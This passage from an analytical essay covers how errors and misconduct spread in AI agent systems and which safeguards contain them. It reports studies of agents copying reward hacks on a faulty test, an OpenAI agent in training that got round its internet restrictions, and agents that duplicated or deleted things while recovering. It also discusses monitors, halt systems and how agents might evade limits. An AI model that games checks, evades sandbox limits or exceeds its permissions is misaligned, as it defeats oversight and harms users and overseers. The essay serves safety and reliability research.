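The drop in the score overstates how much the agents corrected each other. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first in these chains and that Llama always answered last in the chains of three. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims. A fairer estimate comes from a separate comparison of different orders, in which GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 when it answered last. Reading the other answers seems to have reduced its score by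 about a fifth, compared with a drop of more than a third along the chains of three.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because later agents removed some true statements along with the false ones. The change of model could also explain the drop. Jamshidi and colleagues planned to test chains of five and seven agents and to plant errors, but they report results only for chains of two and three in which the errors arose naturally.

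The agents in these chains could check claims against what they already knew, and scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, which are well documented. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, agents could not have used general knowledge to tell that the notice about a data source was out of date. The two sets of results are compatible if agents correct errors when they have independent knowledge of the subject and pass them on when the only evidence comes from an instruction or another agent. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by using both kinds of error in the same teams.

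### How team structure affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of agent team with a single agent that had the same computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming.

| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks failed | Error amplification |
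|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 53.4% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately, with no comparison of their answers | 63.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | By debating with one another | 52.3% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Under a coordinator, with some direct messages | 54.8% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | Under a coordinator that checks their work | 53.7% | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra computing work the agents' coordination problems cause. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. They failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent. Error amplification had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

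The figures still suggest that checking helps. Independent teams did worst because the program that joined their answers never compared them, so every agent's errors went straight into the result. But more communication did not always help. In hybrid teams, 12.4 per cent of the work involved coordination failures such as misunderstood messages, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams. Perrow's objection that extra safeguards add ways to fail may apply here too.

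The task often mattered more than the team's structure. Centralised teams did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately and a coordinator could combine their findings. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, so dividing the task added messages but no useful work.

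Kim's coordinators and Xie's managers have much the same role. Together, the two studies show that a coordinator can catch the workers' errors, but no other agent is well placed to catch the coordinator's. A team that relies on a coordinator therefore needs some other check on the coordinator's instructions and conclusions.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also copy each other's behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid registered 17 experiments in advance and ran them with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

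Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it deliberately wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

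To isolate the cause, Vaid gave other agents records that differed in only one respect. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

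In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where other agents could find a working method.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the automatic check had already accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it.

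**Larger networks.** Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on the second problem, none of the agents copied the cheat, so a large network alone is not enough to make cheating spread.

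The habit of cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Among agents that moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated if they had already seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new agent may therefore act as a kind of partition, although Vaid did not test agents with longer-lasting shared memory.

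### Whether conduct fits the argument

The spread of cheating fits the argument about coupling. Agents could see each other's cheating in the shared record, and those that saw a neighbour cheat were much more likely to cheat themselves. Copied behaviour can pass between agents just as a technical fault can, so it adds to λ in the branching model. The chance that an agent copies it depends heavily on how developers trained that agent, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it appears to have been close to zero in these experiments.

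The experiments also combined a small error, one wrong answer in a test file, with a faulty brake, the automatic check that should have kept bad code out. By accepting cheats, the check also gave the other agents evidence that cheating was allowed. This effect resembles the normalisation of deviance that Barkett and colleagues describe in organisations.

But the agents could have followed their instructions and reported the wrong answer instead of cheating, and many did. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. The first failure therefore came partly from the agents' goals, which Grey and Segerie would class as misalignment, not systemic risk.

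The agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident wish to harm anyone, so the experiments do not contradict the claim that large failures can happen without hostile intent. They also show that an analysis of coupling and brakes can miss the source of a failure. With looser coupling between these agents, cheating would have spread less, but some agents would still have cheated.

### Agents outside the laboratory

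In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised an outside company's systems. Tight coupling and missing brakes can only partly explain incidents of this kind, because an agent's goals can themselves cause harm. People investigating a blackout can usually look for a fault and ask why it spread, but people investigating an agent also have to ask what it was trying to do and whether the same goal would lead it to do something similar elsewhere.

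How much harm an agent can do still depends on its limits. An agent without permission to change a database cannot delete it, either by mistake or on purpose. Permissions also mattered in the failures of much simpler programs. The AWS clean-up program had no goals of its own, but it could delete the plan in use, and Knight Capital's router could trade without a firm-wide limit.

A brake for an agent may need to be stronger than one for an ordinary program, because an agent trying to complete a task might look for a way around its limit, which a faulty router does not do. Such an agent would have some of the advantages that Nagaraj and Lee attribute to attackers. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a limit that has worked against accidents will also work against an agent with a reason to avoid it.

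The experiments don't show how large this risk is. Researchers planted most of the errors, so the experiments measured what happens after an error appears but not how often one appears in ordinary use. The tasks were also short, and no person was responsible for catching errors. In a company, staff might catch an error before it passes from one agent to the next, or they might trust the agents and stop checking.

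Experiments on small teams also cannot show how far an error would spread between teams. By the branching model, an outbreak in a large deployed population would stay small if each affected team passed the error to fewer than one other team on average, but could spread widely if each passed it to more than one. An experiment on a single team of four agents would look the same in both cases, because the error cannot spread beyond those four. Vaid's networks were larger, with 256 agents, but they ran for only a few rounds, and cheating on the first problem was still rising when the runs ended.

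## Design measures and the evidence for them

Designers can limit the damage from a spreading error by loosening the coupling in advance, slowing the spread, stopping the process, or removing the ability to take irreversible actions. Proofs or experiments support some of these measures, while others rest mainly on engineers' experience. With AI agents, the most dependable measures are those that work without the agent's cooperation.

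### Reducing coupling

**Spare capacity** lets the rest of a system take over when one part fails. To survive the loss of either site, a service that runs at two sites needs spare capacity equal to 100 per cent of its load. With three sites it needs 50 per cent, and with five it needs 25 per cent. The support for this measure is strong because it rests on arithmetic, but spare capacity covers only the losses that designers allowed for. A defect that all the sites share can still stop them all.

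**A queue limit** should keep out requests that the server cannot answer before the clients give up. The server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated could answer 50 requests before its clients gave up, so its limit would be 50. It recovered with a queue size below 50 and stayed stuck with one above 50. A limit also means that the server refuses some customers during a brief surge. A fixed number becomes too high if the server slows down, so limiting how long a request may wait is safer.

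**Partitions** keep a failure on one side of a boundary, but each side then needs its own spare capacity. Overlapping groups can reduce the share of customers affected. If eight servers work in four fixed pairs and one customer's faulty requests crash both servers in a pair, a quarter of the customers lose service. If each customer is instead assigned one of the 28 possible pairs, only about 4 per cent share both servers with that customer, and the others still have at least one that works. This assumes that the surviving servers can carry the extra load. Boundaries limited both of the blackouts described earlier, but Microsoft's gateway failure shows that a partition may not contain a failure when operators need it to.

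**Staged release** sends a change to a small group of computers first. If a defect crashes one computer in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with about 10 per cent for a group of 100. Even a larger group cannot reveal a defect like Microsoft's, and waiting for results delays security fixes.

**Variety** among suppliers and models reduces the damage from a common fault. Suppose each of two AI models has a 3 per cent chance of a serious fault in a year. A company that uses one of them for all its agents has a 3 per cent chance of losing every agent. If it divides its agents equally between the two models and the faults are independent, the chance of losing at least half rises to about 6 per cent, but the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.09 per cent. The company then has to maintain two systems, and it can't easily confirm that the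 faults are independent, because both suppliers may use the same cloud provider. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that companies must limit their dependence on any one model before problems occur if systemic risk is to fall, but they did not estimate how much variety would be worth its cost.

### Slowing the spread

A rate limit caps the number of requests, payments or messages that one source may send in a given time. It can work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, but it also delays legitimate bursts of work. A limit on each agent does little if one program can create many agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest a tiny charge on each interaction between agents, similar to proposed taxes on high-frequency trading, but acknowledge that it has risks and drawbacks.

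A retry budget limits repeats to a fixed share of original requests. In the first retry-storm example, a budget of 10 per cent would have held the total to 33 requests a step, just below the server's capacity, so repeats alone could not have sustained the overload. Budgets matter most where several programs call one another in a chain. If each of three programs tries a call up to three times, a single request can reach the last service 27 times. A budget also causes a few requests to fail that would have succeeded with one more attempt.

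Exponential backoff, one of the two remedies for the retry storm, works much better with a random delay. Suppose 1,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment. The server can accept 100 of them a second and rejects the rest.

| How clients retry | Time until all have reconnected |
|---|---|
| All wait exactly 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on | About 17 minutes |
| Each picks a random moment within 20 seconds | About 20 seconds |

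When the clients all wait the same length of time, they arrive together, and 100 get through in each round. The tenth round comes after 1,023 seconds, and the server is idle for nearly all of that time. If the clients instead choose random moments, about 50 arrive each second, well within the server's capacity. The random delay has almost no downside, but it does not help if the clients keep sending more work than the server can handle.

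### Stopping the process

A software circuit breaker sits between a program and the service it calls. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

- **Closed.** Calls pass through, and the breaker counts how many fail.
- **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately, which gives the service time to recover.
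- **Half-open.** After a set wait, the breaker lets a few test calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

The calling program needs a fallback while the breaker is open, such as showing an older copy of the data. A breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. If one of a database's ten sections fails, causing 10 per cent of calls to fail, a breaker set to trip at 5 per cent would cut off the nine healthy sections as well. A separate breaker for each section avoids this but adds settings to maintain. The evidence for software breakers comes mainly from long use, and testing one service is little help in choosing the right threshold for another.

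A position limit caps the total amount that a firm or program may hold or owe. Unlike an alarm, it limits the loss even if nobody notices the error, provided it is connected directly to the system that sends the orders. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had no such connection. Position limits block some legitimate large trades, and they can miss an error spread across many accounts that each stay below the limit.

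Halt orders cover situations that designers did not foresee, but they depend on people to issue them. During the air traffic failure of November 2026, 18 minutes passed between the first instability and the nationwide ground stop, according to the timeline in The Indian Express' *Infographic explainer on US flight chaos* (2026). The stop came in time to protect the aircraft but too late to stop the flood of data.

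### Preventing what cannot be undone

No monitor can interrupt an instantaneous action that gives no warning, so the only protection is to make the action impossible or harder to take, most simply by withholding permission. Nagaraj and Lee add that removing a dangerous capability gives lasting protection, while detection must keep improving as attackers' AI improves. Permissions can be narrow enough to block only the dangerous action. AWS's clean-up program, for example, needed to delete old plans but never the plan in use.

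If an agent needs a dangerous permission, a person can confirm each use. A reviewer who takes one minute per request can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If agents make 5,000 requests a day, the company needs 11 reviewers or must accept hasty approvals. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. Confirmation therefore suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

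**Duplicate actions.** An agent whose request times out cannot tell whether the service never received it, carried it out but lost the reply, or is still working on it. Sending the request again may charge a customer twice, and giving up may leave the work undone. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, in 25,930 episodes. The strongest models usually checked whether an action had taken effect before they repeated it. This worked for only one of three faults:

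| What happened to the original request | Episodes in which the strongest models duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service was still working on it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Suppose a payment goes through 90 seconds after the agent requests it. An agent that checks after 30 seconds finds no payment and sends another request, so the customer pays twice. Li proved that no amount of checking can prevent this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

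An idempotency key solves the problem by giving each operation a unique label that the agent sends with every attempt. The service carries out each labelled operation once and returns the original result for any repeated request. When Li offered keys for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. With software that attached the keys automatically, 99 per cent of episodes ended with every action done exactly once. This is some of the strongest evidence for any measure here, because Li compared the same tasks and faults with and without keys. However, the services were simulated, and agents can only use keys with real services that support them.

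Keys that block duplicate actions prevent only part of the harm when an agent tries to repair its own mistakes. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in which an agent's code failed naturally after some of its commands had taken effect. The agent's next steps did harm in 30 of 143 cases, and the estimated rate was about 25 per cent after adjusting for how the sample was chosen. In two-thirds of the harmful cases, the agent duplicated an action. In the rest, it deleted something, such as a shopping cart the user had filled, or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. The sample included few current models, so the rate may differ for them.

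Trofimov and Novikov also ran a small trial in which the model supplied the keys. Six of 17 recoveries did harm without the keys, and five still did with them, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code. Keys worked much better for Li's agents, but the remaining duplicates came partly from the same mistake. Software outside the model should therefore assign the keys. That software cannot simply treat identical commands as duplicates, because an agent may have a good reason to add the same product to a cart twice. Trofimov and Novikov found that doing so would have caught every harmful command in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but would also have matched necessary commands in 30 episodes.

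A system can also avoid repeating actions after a crash without being able to determine which ones took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent system and replayed its actions 200 times. With the full set of safeguards, the system repeated no actions, compared with 117 for each simpler version. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that compares the agent's records with the outside service, the system still repeated no actions. But in all 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

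After an outage, an organisation may need to make this comparison before it lets agents resume work. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes how the council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed over the weekend after Microsoft restored service in November 2026, and reopened them one by one after checks. The article proposes letting agents read records and prepare work during this period, but not spend money until a person has confirmed which orders went through.

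### Conditions for a sound brake

The failures in earlier sections suggest six conditions, each of which was missing in at least one case:

| Condition | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| It acts faster than the error grows | Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop a router that made thousands of trades a minute |
| It does not depend on what it has to stop | Microsoft's automatic rollback in July 2026 needed the connection it was meant to restore |
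| It leaves the system safe if it fails | The Armagh carriages lost their vacuum brakes when the guard disconnected the pipe |
| Engineers have tested it under realistic load | Nobody had tested Spain's full restart procedure |
| Someone has clear authority to use it | Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router |
| A planned restart follows | AWS had no established procedure for its overloaded server manager |

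Safeguards can easily seem more independent of the system they protect than they are. Eurasia Review points out that an agent, the control that overrides it and the backup application may all need the same login service. If that service fails, staff lose all three at once.

What counts as safe also depends on the system. A breaker that blocks everything when it loses its own connection is safe for a payment program but could be dangerous for a hospital system.

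### What fault injection can show

Fault injection, which Li and Xu used, means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them. Engineers can also repeat an injected fault exactly, which lets them compare two designs. Netflix popularised the method by deliberately breaking parts of its live service, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to AI agents.

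The results depend on which faults the testers choose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories to make them more realistic. It concludes that using a larger model does not by itself make an agent fault-tolerant. Li's results support this conclusion for requests that were still in progress, but not for lost replies, which stronger models handled much better.

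A good test also compares the final state of the accounts or files with what the user asked for. Li found that agents reported success in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so a test that relied on their reports would have missed most of the damage. Trofimov and Novikov found that a rule for detecting repeated commands caught 75 per cent of duplications but only 41 per cent of all harm.

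Testing on a live system can cause the outage it is meant to prevent, so engineers usually begin with a small share of traffic. But a small test may not produce the backlog or heavy load that makes a brake fail. Passing many tests is good evidence that a system can handle the faults tested, but only weak evidence that it can handle combinations nobody has tried.

### Halting AI systems

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that large groups of AI agents should trade and cooperate inside a controlled marketplace with automatic halts. Warning signs would include a rapid rise in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and a surge in new tools. The response would have tiers:

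1. The marketplace raises costs or limits the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market.
2. If that is not enough, it pauses all non-essential activity.
3. The halt automatically sends the problem for analysis, and full activity resumes once someone has classified and, if necessary, contained it.

Stopping one agent may leave its work running elsewhere, so the marketplace would also have to track every task the agent had delegated. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents to keep them from gaming it. This could reduce a magnet effect, but it would also make it harder for users to plan for a halt. The proposal is a set of untested design principles, and the paper calls for prototypes. The proposed layers of defence would help much less if the same weakness disabled several of them.

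OpenAI has built a narrower brake for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. Each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing output. After a halt order, Control Room rejects further requests from that job. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a cache that handles the large number of checks.

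The design meets two of the six conditions well. The check is outside the researchers' code, so faulty code in a job cannot easily prevent a halt. If Control Room goes down, all requests fail and output stops. The drawback is that if Control Room were unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the year, research that needed model output would stop for nearly nine hours.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how the error grows:

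| Error | Growth or damage in 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| Doubles every minute | 1.5 times its original size |
| Doubles every 10 seconds | 11 times |
| Doubles every second | 34 billion times, unless something else limits it |
| Trades at the rate of Knight Capital's router | About $88 million in unwanted positions |
| A single command that deletes a database | The deletion may already be complete |

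The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or a system orders the halt. In September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the reviewer had ordered a halt immediately, the 35 seconds would have added about 3 per cent to the time already lost. Faster detection and a clear rule for stopping would therefore have helped more than a faster shutdown.

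CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that a job's other processes may keep running after the halt, although they can get no more model output. A script that an agent has already started could continue to delete files or send messages. OpenAI has not published independent test results under different conditions, or figures for how often false alerts have stopped jobs. The design is promising, but outsiders know little about how it would perform in an emergency.

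A company can also commit in advance to halting development. OpenAI's policy says that if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. The following month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). A written threshold makes a halt more likely, but the company itself judges whether a model has reached it and would lose time by halting.

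### When nobody can call a pause

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone on it, and Tomašev's marketplace would have similar power over its agents. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Army of None* (2018) that no such authority could halt opposing autonomous weapons. One side's weapon might misread a movement and fire, and the other side's might respond automatically. The fighting could escalate before commanders understood what had started it. Scharre called this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash.

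Several of the conditions for a sound brake are harder to meet in war. Rivals keep their software secret, so they cannot test how their weapons would interact. A country that pauses alone may leave itself open to attack, even if both sides would be safer if they paused together. An enemy may also imitate a halt signal or block a real one.

Each side can still limit its own weapons, for example by restricting where and for how long they operate, or by requiring human approval before they attack a new kind of target. Such limits slow a weapon's response, and a government may drop them if it expects its rival to do the same. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz later proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents at sea. That precedent suggests rivals can agree on rules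 when both fear an accidental war, but it covered ships under human command, whose officers had time to talk. No recorded war has followed the pattern Scharre describes, so his argument rests on an analogy with markets and on the logic of escalation.

### Complexity, cost and misplaced trust

Perrow's objection that safeguards add new ways to fail applies to most of these measures. Hochstein accepts it in *Dijkstra never took a biology course*, but argues that features such as retries, failover and circuit breakers make systems more reliable as well as more complex. Deleting all of a program's error-handling code would make it simpler but less reliable. A reader replied that simplicity still helps when two systems offer the same guarantees. Both points are reasons to prefer brakes that need few parts and little judgement. An idempotency key or a hard spending limit adds less complexity than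 a program that tries to recognise every kind of suspicious behaviour.

Monitoring can take a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also says that its stricter security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a halt need not leave the machines idle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that when OpenAI moved its Astra models to more secure systems in August 2026, their share of its processors fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the difference. The main drawback was delay to the most advanced work, which matters more to a company whose competitors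 have not paused.

Sagan's concern that people take less care when they have a backup applies to brakes too. In the September incident, OpenAI's staff expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and the company said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Regular drills in which the automatic brake fails would give staff practice in stopping a job themselves and show managers how long that takes.

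### Who pays for a brake

A company tends to spend too little on brakes when other people bear most of the losses, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of an outage that would cost it $1 million and its customers $9 million. A brake that prevents the outage costs $300,000 a year. It would prevent an average of $1 million in losses a year, but only $100,000 of that would be the company's, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

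Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers who cannot tell which competing agent is safer may choose a riskier one. They suggest safety certificates that let careful suppliers charge more, fees for actions that burden other users, and deposits that an agent's owner loses if the agent causes harm through malice or negligence. These measures would shift some of the cost back to the firm that creates the risk, but only if somebody can measure the risk or trace the harm.

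Regulators can instead require the brakes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Several of its requirements match the measures above:

- Firms must design their network connections so that they can cut or divide them immediately to stop a problem from spreading.
- Most firms must test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and supervisors select some firms for simulated attacks at least every three years.
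- Before they contract out a critical function, firms must consider whether they would depend too heavily on one supplier, and they must have a plan for leaving it.
- European authorities oversee the technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system.

DORA does not cap the number of firms that may depend on one supplier. A bank can plan its own exit from a cloud company, but the plan may fail if hundreds of other banks try to move at the same time. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a critical supplier's service, although a sudden order could cause the disruption they want to avoid.

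The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced AI models to adopt a safety policy like the one OpenAI publishes, according to Fortune. Requiring a policy is weaker than requiring a working brake, as Knight Capital's certificate of compliance showed. It is too early to measure DORA's effect on outages, because common incident reporting began at the same time as its other requirements, so there are no comparable earlier figures.
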